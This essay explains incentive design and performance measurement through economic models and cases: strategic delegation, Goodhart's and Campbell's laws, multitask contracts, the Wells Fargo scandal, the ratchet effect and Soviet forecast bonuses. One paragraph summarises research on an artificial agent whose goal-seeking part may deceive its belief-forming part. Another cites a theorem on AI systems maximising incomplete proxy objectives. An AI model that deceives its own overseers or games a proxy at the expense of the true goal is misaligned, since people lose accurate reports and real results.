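Suppose two firms sell the same product. Each unit costs £30 to make, and the price in pounds is 60 minus the total number of units the firms sell. Each firm's manager chooses how many to make. If both managers maximise their own firm's profit, each makes 10, the price is £40, and each firm earns £100.

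Now one owner tells her manager to maximise a mixture of three-quarters profit and one-quarter sales revenue. This equals revenue minus three-quarters of cost, so the manager behaves as if a unit cost £22.50 to make. The rival manager knows this, expects her to sell aggressively, and cuts output to 7.5 units. The first manager makes 15, the price falls to £37.50, and her firm earns £112.50 while the rival earns £56.25.

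A manager who maximised profit could not get the same result by announcing that she would make 15 units. If the rival cut output to 7.5, she could earn more by making only 11.25. The rival would foresee this and not cut so far. The different objective helps because it makes the threat believable.

But the rival's owner can do the same. When both owners choose their managers' objectives this way, each settles on four-fifths profit and one-fifth revenue. Each firm makes 12 units and earns £72, less than if both managers had pursued only profit. Yet an owner who went back to pure profit while the rival kept the mixed objective would earn only £64.

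The argument assumes that each manager knows the other's contract. If the rival did not know about the aggressive manager's contract, it would keep making 10 units, she would make 13.75, and her firm would earn about £86 instead of £100. Fershtman and Judd defend the assumption by arguing that owners rarely change these contracts, so rivals would eventually learn them, and that each owner wants them known. An owner might still be tempted to announce an aggressive contract and privately tell the manager to ignore it, and a rival who suspected this would not cut output.

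How owners should distort a manager's objective also depends on how firms compete. If firms sell somewhat different products and compete by setting prices, each owner wants a manager who keeps prices high, because that encourages the rival to raise prices too. Both firms then earn more than if their managers maximised profit. Sklivas reached similar conclusions about both kinds of competition. A firm with no rivals has no such reason to distort its manager's objective, and the reason weakens as the number of rivals grows. The model is therefore a poor argument for sales targets in general, but it shows that owners who want as much profit as possible should not always tell their managers to maximise it.

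An honest accountant is a more dependable asset than an aggressive sales manager, because the benefit remains even if every company has one. A bank's trust in one company's books does not reduce another company's profit, whereas aggressive sales managers cancel out each other's gains.

### Keeping the accountant honest

Like a sales manager's contract, an accountant's commitment works only if others can see it. A bank that expects her to lie will refuse the loan even if she is honest. Companies therefore rely on accounting standards, outside auditors and the threat of prosecution, which a bank can know about without knowing her.

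WorldCom had these safeguards too. Beresford and colleagues blamed inadequate audits by Arthur Andersen and weak financial controls, and found that staff were afraid to object to entries they knew Sullivan had ordered. It is hard to bind an accountant to accuracy if the person who can fire her wants a different figure.

Accountants inside a company's business units face a milder form of this conflict every day. These *controllers* help their unit's manager make decisions but also report on the unit to head office. Eskenazi et al. (2016) note that professional norms require controllers to protect the integrity of the figures, while unit managers often have reason to misrepresent performance and may pressure the controllers. The obvious remedy is for head office to emphasise the controller's duty to report accurately more strongly.

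Maas and Matějka (2009), in *Balancing the dual responsibilities of business unit controllers*, argued that emphasising controllers' duty to head office could backfire. Controllers who still have to work closely with their unit's manager may become less sure what their job is and feel conflicting demands, and so tolerate more misreporting. In a survey of 134 controllers, those whose jobs put more emphasis on the duty to head office reported more conflict and ambiguity, and both were related to misreporting. The survey can't establish causation, since head offices may stress accuracy most where they already distrust the unit. It does suggest that telling a controller to be accurate is not enough if her working life still depends on pleasing the unit's manager.

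An accountant's character also matters. *Why business unit controllers bias accounting figures* (2009), an experiment with 136 management accountants, found that neither social pressure nor involvement in management was necessary or sufficient for someone to bias the figures. It emphasised differences in personality instead. A company can therefore make honesty more likely through its choice of whom to hire, though a bank would find that choice harder to observe than an audit.

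Finance chiefs have the same two duties on a larger scale: they help to run the company and are responsible for its accounts. If a finance chief's bonus depends on reported profit, the company is paying him according to a figure it needs him to report honestly. WorldCom's board approved a bonus plan that rewarded short-term revenue growth, and the investigators thought this plan might have encouraged the misconduct. Indjejikian and Matějka (2009) found survey evidence that the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, the American law passed after the Enron and WorldCom scandals, made firms more concerned about the integrity of their reports. Firms responded by giving finance chiefs more reason to focus on their duties to shareholders.

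Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, a paper on the theory of artificial agents, describe the same conflict inside a single agent. One part forms beliefs, and another pursues a goal and uses those beliefs to judge its progress, so the second part may gain by deceiving the first. They suggest that subgoals should "point back" to the main goal, though they concede that treating the parts as separate agents is not very realistic. Rohin Shah replied in a comment on the blog version, *Subsystem Alignment* (2018), that an agent can pursue a subgoal for a limited time, or with a limited range of actions, without trying to achieve it whatever the consequences.

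The accountant's objective comes with limits on her time and methods. She has to close the books by the fifth working day, and she may query a bill but not shut down the factory to make its costs easier to measure. Without the deadline, an accountant who cared only about accuracy could spend months checking the June ledger.

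## How a measured objective pulls work away from the real goal

The company can easily see whether the accountant closed the books by the fifth working day, but not how many errors she left in them. Suppose her manager pays her a bonus for closing quickly and hopes she will also be accurate. Speed is then a *proxy measure*, a quantity that the company observes and rewards in place of what it wants. A proxy measure's *distortion* is the mismatch between the actions that raise it and the actions that raise long-run profit.

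### Rewarding one thing and hoping for another

*On the folly of rewarding A, while hoping for B* (Kerr, 1995), a revision of a 1975 essay, describes organisations that reward one kind of behaviour but want another. In one case, an American insurance company wanted the clerks in its health claims division to pay surgical claims accurately, and it measured accuracy by counting returned cheques and letters of complaint. Policyholders complained when the company paid them too little, but usually kept quiet when it paid them too much. The doctor's statement often left it unclear which of two operations, with different allowances, the patient had had. A clerk could write and ask, but the company also tracked how many claims the clerks paid within two days. New clerks soon learned the rule "When in doubt, pay it out!"

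The company's pay rises gave clerks more reason to attend than to work well. Up to two people in each section could get 5% for outstanding work. Almost everyone else got 4%, and even grossly negligent clerks got 3%. But a clerk who was absent or late three times in six months lost the whole rise. On a salary of $20,000, excellent work was worth an extra $200, while a third absence cost at least $600. Kerr says the company hoped for performance, rewarded attendance and got attendance. Even attendance was not reliable, because the company counted the number of absences and not the days missed. A clerk who was off sick for the second time could avoid a third absence by staying at home until the first was more than six months old.

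Kerr also compared American soldiers in two wars. In the Second World War they went home when their side won. In Vietnam they went home when their tour of duty ended, however the war was going, and Kerr says that mutineers were more likely to be sent to rest than to suffer for it. He concluded that obeying a dangerous order made sense for a soldier who wanted to get home from the Second World War, but not for one who wanted to get home from Vietnam. This case is weaker than the insurance company's because the wars differed in many other ways. One soldier's obedience also hardly changes the date of victory, so the free-riding that weakens profit sharing should have weakened this incentive too.

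Kerr blamed such schemes partly on managers' liking for simple, quantifiable standards, which he thought could succeed where work is highly predictable. He also suggested that some employers get exactly what they want and only claim to want something else. Others put fairness before efficiency, as with fixed tours in Vietnam, which spread the danger among more people.

Boettger and Greer (1994), in *On the Wisdom of Rewarding A While Hoping for B*, replied that organisations often have to serve two contradictory goals, and that inconsistent rewards can then be sensible. A police force may officially exist to fight crime, but much of its useful work is closer to social work, so rewarding only crime-fighting would harm both the force and the public. In a period of great change, such as the clean-up of Eastern Europe's environment, a polluting factory may need support for a while. Some employees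 report to both a product manager and the head of a specialist department, whose demands nobody can fully reconcile. Boettger and Greer would rather teach people to handle conflicting demands than expect the organisation to remove them.

By this reasoning, a company could sensibly reward the accountant for speed, which it can measure, and rely on her training for accuracy. Kerr accepted that some people do a good job without being rewarded for it, but wrote that the employer is then "only a fortunate bystander". That seems unfair to an employer who hired and trained her with this in mind. *On the folly of hoping for A (2008)* also criticises accounting research since Kerr for coming to treat measurement and pay as enough to produce the behaviour a company wants. But a large enough bonus for speed may lead the accountant to neglect accuracy despite her conscience.

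### Goodhart's law and Campbell's law

In the early 1970s many central banks set targets for the money supply as an intermediate objective for controlling inflation. Each country tended to choose the definition of money that had so far had the most stable relationship with national income, and hence with inflation. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down, often most severely for the definition the central bank had chosen. The British economist Charles Goodhart told a conference in Sydney that year that a statistical pattern "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". He recalls in *Goodhart's law* (2018) that he meant this as a joke, and that it rested on limited observation and no deeper theory.

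Steele (1999), in *What is Goodhart's Law?*, explains that the pattern may be real rather than a coincidence, but still depend on the institutions in place when the data were collected. Suppose a company has twenty accounts offices, and those that close their books fastest also make the fewest errors, because good organisation helps with both. If head office starts paying for speed, a badly organised office can close just as fast by checking less, and speed will no longer indicate accuracy.

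A measure may also disappoint when nobody reacts to the target, because a central bank that picks the most stable of several relationships will probably pick one that was stable partly by luck. Goodhart adds that authorities who have set a target want to report success, so they may overlook manipulation that they notice and let the measure degrade. The best-known version of his law, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", is Marilyn Strathern's from 1997. It is more sweeping than Goodhart's original claim that a statistical pattern tends to collapse when it is used for control.

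Campbell (2011), a reprint of a 1976 paper by the American psychologist Donald Campbell, argues that the more governments rely on a statistic to make decisions, the more pressure there will be to corrupt it and the more it will distort the activity it is supposed to monitor. Some American police forces provided examples of both when they came under pressure over their clearance rate, the proportion of crimes they solved. An officer could improve the rate by not recording a complaint until somebody had solved the crime, which made the statistic wrong. Police and prosecutors could also offer burglars lighter sentences for confessing to other unsolved burglaries, and the burglar who confessed to the most got the best deal. The sociologist Jerome Skolnick believed that burglars often confessed to some they had not committed, in which case the police closed files on crimes whose real culprits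 were still free.

Replacing one measure with another may only distort the work in a different way. When an employment office judged its staff by how many cases they handled, the staff rushed interviews. When it judged them by how many people they placed in jobs, they concentrated on the easiest cases and neglected the people who most needed help.

Campbell admitted that most of his evidence was anecdotal. His comparison of votes and census figures in Chicago is more systematic, though it covers only one city. People distrusted the vote count and trusted the census, even though officials took elaborate precautions with voting and very few with the census. Campbell thought this was because jobs, money and power had always depended on votes, whereas politicians had until recently made little use of the census. If he was right, a measure's good record before rewards depend on it is weak evidence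 of how it will perform afterwards.

Campbell thought safeguards could help. In Texarkana, contractors whose pay depended on pupils' gains in test scores taught the pupils the answers to specific questions in the final test, but an outside evaluator found out. Campbell wanted to build such independent checks into the system. Like many others, he also expected several imperfect indicators to work better than one.

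### When two tasks compete for attention

Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, explain why a reward for one task can damage another. Performance pay affects how people divide their attention between tasks as well as how hard they work. They start with a dispute over paying teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Opponents feared that teachers would neglect curiosity, creative thinking and good writing in favour of the basic skills in the tests.

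In the most extreme version of the model, the tasks are equally tiring and the employee doesn't mind how she divides her time between them. Suppose the accountant will willingly work eight hours a day for her salary, and the value of her day's work in pounds is

50 × √(hours spent closing the books × hours spent checking for errors).

Each task is worthless unless the accountant also does some of the other. On a fixed salary, she is happy to follow her manager's suggestion of four hours on each, and the day's work is worth £200. If the manager then adds a bonus of £1 for each hour's progress towards closing, she moves all eight hours to closing, perhaps stays a little late, and produces nothing of value. A bonus of a penny would have almost the same effect.

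Holmstrom and Milgrom proved that in a case like this the best contract pays a fixed wage, even if the employee doesn't mind risk. In home renovation, their own example, delays are common and disruptive, but homeowners rarely write a penalty for lateness into the contract. They suggest this is because a homeowner cannot measure courtesy, helpful advice or attention to detail, and a builder racing to avoid a penalty would skimp on them. Commercial buyers can specify and check quality more easily, and their contracts often reward punctuality. Holmstrom and Milgrom concede that homeowners may also leave out penalties because they often change the design halfway through, which would void the deadline.

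The result depends on the accountant being willing to work eight hours without a bonus. If she would do nothing for a fixed salary, the company would have to motivate her some other way.

An employer could, for example, split the job. In a version of their model with two employees and many small tasks, Holmstrom and Milgrom found that the employer should make one person responsible for each task, and should put the easily measured tasks in one job and the rest in the other. One clerk could then close the books and earn a large bonus for speed, while another, on a salary, checked for errors. This should work well if neither clerk's work affects the other's, but a clerk paid only for speed may leave many errors for the checker to fix. However, Corts (2007) showed in *Teams versus individual accountability* that it is sometimes better for several people to share the tasks that are hard to measure,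 and that making workers jointly accountable can be best when the conflict between tasks is severe.

The company can also encourage one task by making the alternatives less attractive. Holmstrom and Milgrom argue that an office worker on a fixed wage should face tighter limits on personal business during working hours than a salesperson on commission, because the commission already gives the salesperson a reason to work. Strict office rules may therefore substitute for bonuses where performance is hard to measure.

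Some evidence fits their theory. Among makers of electronic components, the best predictor of whether a firm employed its own sales staff rather than independent agents was how difficult it was to measure each person's sales. In fast food, franchisees pay at most 10% of their sales in royalties and keep the rest, while the managers of almost identical company-owned restaurants typically receive no explicit incentives. Holmstrom and Milgrom explain that franchisees have a reason to protect the long-run value of their business because they own it. A salaried manager with a large commission might run the restaurant down to increase this year's sales.

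### How well a measure matches the goal

A company may have to use an imperfect measure because it has nothing better. *Distortion and Risk in Optimal Incentive Contracts* (Baker, 2002) describes performance measures by two properties, distortion and risk. In a simple version of the model without risk, the accountant chooses how much effort to put into each of several activities, and **a** lists these amounts. The list **f** gives what a unit of effort on each activity adds to the company's profit, and **g** gives what it adds to the measure. The total added to profit is **f**·**a**, the sum of each activity's effort multiplied by its effect on profit. The measure is **g**·**a**. The cost of her effort is |**a**|²/2, half the sum of the squared amounts.

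If the company pays her *b* for each unit of the measure, she maximises *b*(**g**·**a**) − |**a**|²/2, so she chooses **a** = *b***g**. She divides her effort according to how each activity affects the measure, whatever it does for profit. The surplus, after subtracting the cost of her effort, is

*b*(**f**·**g**) − *b*²|**g**|²/2.

It peaks when the bonus rate is

*b* = **f**·**g**/|**g**|².

The surplus is then (**f**·**g**)²/(2|**g**|²). If the company could choose her effort directly, it would set **a** = **f** and achieve |**f**|²/2. The bonus therefore achieves a fraction

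(**f**·**g**)²/(|**f**|²|**g**|²)

of what is possible. This is the square of the cosine of the angle between **f** and **g**, if both are drawn as arrows. The fraction is 1 if the arrows point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. Their length doesn't affect it, because a company that measures speed in hours instead of days can simply pay less per unit.

Suppose a unit of effort adds 3 to profit if the accountant spends it on closing faster and 4 if she spends it on catching errors, so **f** = (3, 4). The surplus is largest when she puts 3 units into speed and 4 into catching errors. Her work is then worth 9 + 16 = 25 and costs her 12.5, for a surplus of 12.5. If the company measures only speed, **g** = (1, 0) and the best rate is 3. She puts 3 units into speed and none into catching errors. Her work is worth 9 and costs her 4.5, so the surplus is 4.5, or 36% of what is possible.

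A larger bonus makes the books close faster but leaves the company worse off. At a rate of 6, the accountant's effort is worth 18 and costs 18, so there is no net gain. At a rate of 10, it is worth 30 and costs 50, a loss of 20, even though the speed measure is more than three times what it was at a rate of 3. The company bears that loss because it has to pay her enough in total to make up for the effort, or she will leave.

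The next table compares other measures, each with its best bonus rate. In the last row, the accountant can also close the books faster with a trick that adds nothing to profit, such as leaving awkward invoices until next month.

| What the company measures | Best rate | Surplus | Share of what is possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed only | 3 | 4.5 | 36% |
| Errors caught only | 4 | 8 | 64% |
| Speed and errors caught, counted equally | 3.5 | 12.25 | 98% |
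| Speed, which she can also raise by a trick | 1.5 | 2.25 | 18% |

A measure that covers both tasks with slightly wrong weights does almost as well as a perfect one, so the company loses far more by leaving a task out than by weighting it badly. If the company doesn't know about the trick and keeps paying 3, the worker puts 3 units of effort into real speed and 3 into the trick, and the surplus is zero.

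Random noise in the measure adds risk, which lowers the best surplus to (**f**·**g**)²/(2(|**g**|² + *rv*)), where *v* is the variance of the noise and *r* is the accountant's dislike of risk, as in the earlier model of bonuses. Suppose an auditor could score her work with the correct weights on the two tasks, **g** = (0.6, 0.8), but only noisily. With *r* = 1, the surplus would be 12.5/(1 + *v*). This is higher than the surplus from a perfectly precise measure of speed as long as *v* is below about 1.8.

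In this example, a bonus for speed does not reduce the effort she puts into catching errors, which would be zero without a bonus too. The company loses because it pays for too much speed. Holmstrom and Milgrom's more general formula allows the tasks to compete. Suppose the accountant takes enough pride in her work to do some of each without a bonus, and each unit of effort on one task raises the cost of a further unit on the other by *k*. If the company measures speed without noise and cannot measure errors at all, the best bonus rate for speed is

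*b* = 3 − 4*k*.

The rate is 3 if the tasks don't interfere with each other, as before. It falls to 1 if *k* = 0.5 and to zero if *k* = 0.75. Above that, the formula gives a negative rate, which would penalise speed, but she could easily avoid the penalty by closing late, so the company should pay no bonus. When working on one task makes the other easier, *k* is negative and the company should pay more than 3. The right bonus for the same measure can therefore be large in one office and zero in another.

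### Software sales, Chinese factories and Wells Fargo

Ian Larkin's 2014 article *The Cost of High-Powered Incentives* examines a large software vendor whose commission rate rose with the amount a salesperson sold in a quarter. Suppose the rate is 5% on the first £1 million of a quarter's sales and 10% on anything above that. A salesperson has two customers who will each pay £1 million, one this quarter and one next quarter, and she would earn £50,000 from each. If she offers the second customer a 20% discount to sign this quarter, she earns £50,000 on the first deal and £80,000 on the second. She gains £30,000 and the company loses £200,000 of revenue.

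Larkin found that the vendor's salespeople did accept significantly lower prices in quarters when closing a deal would benefit them most, and that this mispricing cost the vendor 6–8% of its revenue. Revenue is quite close to what a company wants from its sales staff. Most of the distortion came from how the commission depended on dates. Continental's staff responded to a time limit in a similar way when they hurried the planes that were about to count as late.

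Hong, Hossain and colleagues tested the multitask model more directly in an experiment in Chinese factories (*Testing the Theory of Multitasking*, 2018). They offered workers a bonus for quantity and also tracked quality, collecting more than 2,200 observations of 126 workers. Among workers on a flat base wage, the bonus greatly increased quantity and sharply reduced quality. Workers already on piece rates produced only slightly more, and the quality of their work did not change. The researchers' version of the model predicted both results. Workers long paid by the piece may already have been cutting corners, so the experiment doesn't show that piece rates protect quality.

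Managers at the American bank Wells Fargo set branch staff targets for selling more accounts and cards to existing customers. Customers with several accounts are usually more profitable than those with one, so the number of accounts probably seemed a reasonable proxy for profit. In September 2016 the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau found that employees had opened accounts without customers' permission to meet the targets and earn bonuses. According to the bureau's order, the bank's own analysis identified 1,534,280 deposit accounts and 565,443 credit card applications that customers might not have authorised. The deposit accounts had brought in about $2 million in fees, an average of roughly $1.30 each.

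The bank had dismissed about 5,300 employees over these practices since 2011, and the regulator fined it $100 million. In 2020 it agreed to pay $3 billion to settle federal investigations. The Justice Department blamed pressure from managers as well as the sales goals. Staff who fear for their jobs have a reason to open false accounts even if they earn nothing extra, so the case doesn't show how much bonuses contributed.

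### Pushing a proxy as far as it will go

Many people now use Goodhart's name for a broader problem than the one he described. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) applies it to cases where people rely on a metric so heavily that pursuing it further is useless or harmful. In 2020 Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell published a theorem about when this happens. Their model was meant for AI systems with incomplete objectives, but it applies equally well to an accounts office. Neth's philosophy paper *Against Proxy Optimization* restates the theorem and criticises its main condition.

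In the model, the world is a list of features, such as how fast the accountant closes the books and how accurate they are. Each feature has a minimum value, and increasing any feature uses more of a limited budget. The true goal depends on every feature, while the proxy leaves out at least one. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell first proved that anyone who maximises the proxy will drive every omitted feature to its minimum. If accuracy were still above its minimum, the accountant could raise the proxy by checking a little less and using the time to close a little faster, so she would not yet have maximised it.

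This doesn't prove that the company ends up worse off, because the extra speed might be worth more than the lost accuracy. Their main theorem therefore adds a condition called *compactness*. Roughly, it means that anyone who keeps cutting some features and raising others will eventually either exceed the budget or push the true goal below any given level. If the condition holds, any proxy omits a feature that could do unlimited damage. If that feature can fall far enough, maximising the proxy will eventually push the true goal below any given level and keep it there.

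Neth argues that compactness is both too weak and too strong. It is too weak because the damage depends on how far the omitted feature can fall. In Neth's example, two features, *x* and *y*, cannot be negative and must satisfy the budget 2*ˣ* + 2*ʸ* ≤ 20. The true goal is *x* + *y*, and the proxy is *x* alone. If *x* is the accountant's speed and *y* her accuracy, maximising speed takes her to *x* = 4.25 and *y* = 0, for a total of 4.25. The company is worse off if she started with 3 of each, for a total of 6, but better off if she started with 2 of each, for a total of 4, even though compactness holds in both cases.

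This condition is too strong because it excludes any goal with a limit on how bad things can get. A company whose owners can lose no more than their investment has such a goal, but a badly chosen target can still harm the company.

Neth proposes a different condition, *actual balance*, which requires that some feature the proxy omits is now above its minimum, and that every achievable situation with that feature at its minimum is worse than the present one. If both hold, maximising the proxy must eventually leave the company worse off than when it started. The condition holds if the accountant starts with 3 of each but not if she starts with 2. It is therefore a better guide to which companies should worry, since a company with good books has more to lose from a bonus for speed than one whose books are already poor.

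Both results concern the effects of maximising a proxy. They don't show how soon the harm begins, and a real accountant would tire long before reaching the maximum. Neth suggests that people could pursue a proxy for a while and stop when the true goal starts to suffer, but notes that they may not notice in time. For example, auditors may not find an accounting mistake made in June until the following spring.

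A company can also limit the damage by raising the minimum. In Neth's example, suppose the finance director refuses to accept books with an accuracy below 2. An accountant who cares only about speed will then stop at *x* = 4 and *y* = 2, for a total of 6 instead of 4.25. With a minimum of 3, the total is 6.58, close to the best possible 6.64. The director must be able to tell when accuracy falls below the minimum, but she doesn't need to measure it finely or pay for it. As with an auditor's checks, low accuracy is easier to detect in a cash balance than in an estimate of unpaid debts.

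## Setting objectives for people who know more than their superiors

The finance director has to know what the accounts office can manage before setting a closing date or a minimum standard of accuracy. The accountant knows this best, but she has a reason to understate it because she will have to meet whatever target the director sets. Hayek wanted to leave decisions to the person on the spot because that person has local information that superiors lack, but this lack also makes it hard for superiors to set the right objective.

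### Padded budgets and understated capacity

Suppose the accountant's office can usually close the books in four working days, and she earns a bonus whenever she meets the deadline. The director asks her what deadline would be realistic, and she says seven days, to be safe. The director has heard padded estimates before, so the director takes off two days and sets the deadline at five. An accountant in another office, who truthfully says four, gets a deadline of two and learns to pad her next estimate.

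In *Paying People to Lie*, Jensen (2003) argues that when almost any company sets its budget, subordinates understate what they can do, superiors overstate it to compensate, and nobody has a reason to give the accurate figure that the company needs to coordinate its work. At a large drinks company, a regional vice-president of sales forecast far too little demand for one quarter so that he could easily beat the forecast. The operations staff believed him, and the region ran out of the company's main product during the holiday season. At another company, the annual budget took from May to November to negotiate. Over five years, net income was the only budgeted figure the company achieved. Revenue and spending were always at least 10% off budget, and managers usually cut research and investment to reach the profit target.

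These are anecdotes, and Jensen knew of no good estimate of the total cost. His best figure came from the sociologist Donald Roy, who worked in a machine shop for almost a year and secretly recorded what he and his colleagues produced. Roy estimated that output would have been 33–150% higher if the pay scheme had not led them to hold back. Jensen inferred that productivity could rise by 50–100% wherever such schemes exist, but one shop is limited evidence for such a general claim.

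The Soviet Union had the same problem across its whole economy. Weitzman described in *The new Soviet incentive model* (1976) how a factory manager whose bonus depended on meeting the plan would try to convince the planners that the factory could produce very little. The planners usually needed a team of expert assessors to set targets, and they still quarrelled with managers over them.

Weitzman argued that the planners set targets, rather than just paying for each unit produced, because they had to know in advance roughly who would make what, especially for parts like ball bearings that other factories were waiting for. So they needed the factory managers' forecasts, even though the managers had good reason to make them too low.

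### The ratchet effect

Soviet planners also based each year's target on the previous year's output, so a manager who did well faced a harder target the next year. Holding back output to avoid a harder target is called the *ratchet effect*. *The "Ratchet Principle" and Performance Incentives* (Weitzman, 1980) analyses how much this effect weakens the incentive a bonus provides.

Suppose a manager earns a bonus *b* for each unit above the target, and the next target absorbs a share *k* of any overshoot. One extra unit this year raises next year's target by *k*, the following year's by *k*(1 − *k*), the one after that by *k*(1 − *k*)², and so on. These increases add up to exactly 1. The manager eventually gives back the whole bonus on the extra unit, and gains only because he receives the money before he has to return it. If the interest rate is *r*, what he gives back is worth *bk*/(*k* +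 *r*) today, which leaves him with

*b* − *bk*/(*k* + *r*) = *b*/(1 + *k*/*r*).

With *k* = 0.4 and *r* = 0.1, a fifth of the bonus remains. A manager promised £10 for an extra unit gains only £2, so he won't make it if he would want £3 for the extra effort. The company could offer £50 a unit to restore the original incentive, but luck would then affect his pay five times as much.

The formula assumes that the manager stays in the job indefinitely. If he leaves at the end of this year, he keeps the full £10 and his successor inherits the higher target. Bhaskar (2013), in *The Ratchet Effect Re-examined*, mentions research on transferring people between jobs for this reason. But Jensen points out that managers who expect to move have more reason to boost this year's results at the expense of later ones.

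Bhaskar also showed that this problem can arise even when the manager knows no more than his superior at the outset. Suppose a company installs a new machine, and neither the manager nor his superior knows how hard it is to run. If the manager secretly slacks, his superior may take the poor output as a sign that the machine is difficult, and offer better terms next year. A large enough bonus would stop him slacking, but in Bhaskar's model it would push him to work harder than the company wants. The company can sometimes solve this by paying him more than he could get elsewhere.

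### Who holds back, and who does not

Bouwens and Kroos (2011), in *Target ratcheting and effort reduction*, looked for the ratchet effect among retail store managers whose sales targets depended on the previous year's sales. Managers who were doing well after three quarters reduced their sales activity in the fourth. Holding back seems to have worked, because those who did so were more likely to beat the next year's target than those who kept going.

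The most detailed evidence comes from CCU, Chile's largest drinks company, which Bojilov, Brahm and Poblete (2025) studied in *Measuring the Output Reduction due to Incentive Ratcheting in the Field*. Until August 2016, supervisors in about half of CCU's sales force set each salesperson's monthly goal as they saw fit. Some ratcheted the goal, raising it after a good month, much more than others did. CCU then put everyone on the same published formula. After the change, sales rose more for salespeople whose supervisors had ratcheted more, by about 19% for each standard deviation of ratcheting. The researchers estimated that removing ratcheting altogether would raise sales by 34–39%, but called this an upper bound, because the company would have to promise never to use past results in setting goals.

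CCU's formula didn't remove it either. Each month's goal is the sum of 25% of sales in the previous month, 15% of sales two months earlier, 10% of sales three months earlier and 50% of sales in the same month a year earlier. These weights add up to 1, so selling an extra crate of beer adds one crate in total to the goals of the next twelve months. Under the formula, a salesperson's daily sales were 12% lower when they had reached 90–100% of the month's goal than when they had reached less than 80%, and at least 18% lower once they had passed the goal. CCU paid no extra commission above 125% of the goal, which may explain some of the slowdown after salespeople passed the goal but can hardly explain the slowdown before it.

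Other workers barely responded to a ratchet. Abeler, Huffman and Raymond (2023), in *Incentive Complexity, Bounded Rationality and Effort Provision*, randomly assigned 1,294 new warehouse workers to a scheme with or without one. In their model, a fully rational worker would have slowed down by at least 5.5% under the ratchet, but the actual reduction was 0.1%, which could easily be chance. These workers did respond to money, since effort had risen by 12.5% when the firm first added a bonus with fixed target speeds to their hourly wage. In online experiments, warehouse workers reacted more strongly to a simpler version of the ratchet. Many had therefore probably failed to notice what the complicated scheme would do to their future pay, whereas CCU's salespeople had had years to learn how their goals worked.

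Senior managers may not face much of a ratchet. *The Ratchet Effect* (Matejka, Mahlendorf and Schäffer, 2020) used nine annual surveys of managers and found that targets rose after good years, but that managers thought the new targets were easier to meet than the old ones. A higher target doesn't punish good performance if the business has improved by more than the target rose. Competition for staff can also protect workers. It almost eliminated the ratchet effect in the experiments in *Competition and the Ratchet Effect* (Charness, Kuhn and Villeval, 2011), but CCU had few rivals for its salespeople.

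How much targets rise after a good result also depends on trust. SF Magazine's *Reversing the Ratchet Effect* reports a study of bank managers by Bol and Lill. When managers beat their targets, the next target rose by an average of 60% of the excess where they and their superiors had little trust in each other, and 27% where they had a lot. At an interest rate of 10%, Weitzman's formula would leave managers with 14% of their bonus where trust was low and 27% where it was high. Even with high trust, managers who work this out have only a weak incentive to beat their targets.

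Another remedy is to set a unit's target partly by the results of similar units, as IESE Business School suggests in an account of research on 376 travel agency branches. If bookings rise at every branch, the superior can infer that the market has improved and raise everyone's target. When only one branch improves, the superior can wait to see whether the gain lasts before raising that branch's target, so its manager loses less by having a good year.

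### A bonus for an honest forecast

In 1971 the Soviet Union introduced a bonus scheme meant to get honest forecasts from factory managers. The planners gave each factory a tentative target and bonus. The manager could then choose a higher or lower target, and the planned bonus rose or fell with it. After production, he received more than the planned bonus if he beat the target he had chosen, and less if he missed it.

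For example, suppose the tentative target is 100. The manager gains 2 for each unit he adds to the target, gains 1 for each unit he produces above the target he chooses, and loses 3 for each unit he falls short of it. If he knows that the factory can make 120, his bonus on top of the tentative one is as follows.

| Target he chooses | For raising the target | For beating or missing it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
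| 110 | 20 | +10 | 30 |
| 120 | 40 | 0 | 40 |
| 130 | 60 | −30 | 30 |

He earns the most by telling the truth. A unit he promises and delivers earns 2, while a unit he conceals earns only 1. A unit he promises but fails to deliver earns 2 and then costs 3. The scheme works whenever the rate for raising the target lies between the reward for exceeding it and the penalty for missing it, and the Soviet rules required a gap of at least 30% on each side.

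Weitzman showed that a manager who is unsure how much the factory will make should set his target so that his probability of meeting it equals the penalty rate minus the forecast rate, divided by the penalty rate minus the rate for beating the target. In this example, that is (3 − 2)/(3 − 1), or one half. If every output from 110 to 130 is equally likely, he should choose 120. A penalty of 5 would raise the probability to 75% and lower his target to 115, which might suit a factory that makes such parts. Weitzman advised planners to base the three rates on what a promised unit, an unexpected unit and a missing unit were worth to the economy, but he saw no sign that they had seriously analysed this.

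Jensen's remedy for budget games is a special case of this scheme. He wants companies to keep budgets for planning but to make pay rise in a straight line with results, so that the same result earns the same pay whatever the budget was. If all three rates are 2, a manager who makes 120 earns 40 whether he forecasts 110, 120 or 130. He then has no financial reason to lie, but none to forecast carefully either, and he may still prefer a low forecast if it gets him more staff or an easier year. Staff could also work somewhat less hard if the company ignores targets when setting pay. *Incentive and Sorting Effects of Challenging Performance Targets* studied shop workers whose monthly targets became harder or easier to reach because of unusual weather, and found that challenging but achievable targets increase daily sales.

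The ratchet can remove the Soviet scheme's incentive to forecast honestly. Suppose next year's tentative target rises by 40% of the amount by which this year's forecast exceeded the old target, and the interest rate is again 10%. A manager who can make 120 gains 1 this year by raising his forecast from 119 to 120. But this also raises the tentative targets of later years, which costs him 2 × 0.4/(0.4 + 0.1), or 1.6, in today's money, so he would rather forecast too little. At these rates he will be honest only if the planners raise the target by less than 10% of the excess. They could instead base the next tentative target on what the factory actually makes. His forecasts would then stay honest, but an extra unit would be worth only 0.4 to him instead of 2, so he might make less.

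Weitzman knew about this problem but thought the reform would reduce it, because the planners were supposed to fix the rates and tentative targets for all five years of a plan at once. He also warned that the authorities had sometimes adjusted earlier schemes to even out bonuses between enterprises, which defeats the purpose if they do it systematically. The economist Grigoriadis concludes in lecture slides that letting factories choose their own targets did not work in practice, because the planners responded by raising the next targets.

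The planners had a commitment problem like that of the loyal accountant and the sceptical bank. They wanted managers to believe that an honest forecast would not be used against them, but once they had the forecast, they wanted to use it. Bhaskar notes that Lincoln Electric, an American manufacturer, built a reputation for never cutting a piece rate when its workers turned out to be fast. Keeping such a promise is expensive because the company must go on paying the old rate after learning that the job is easy.

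### Discretion up to a limit

A superior can also let the better-informed person decide, but rule out some of the choices. Holmstrom introduced this *delegation problem* in 1977. The approach suits cases where the company doesn't use money to correct the person's preferences.

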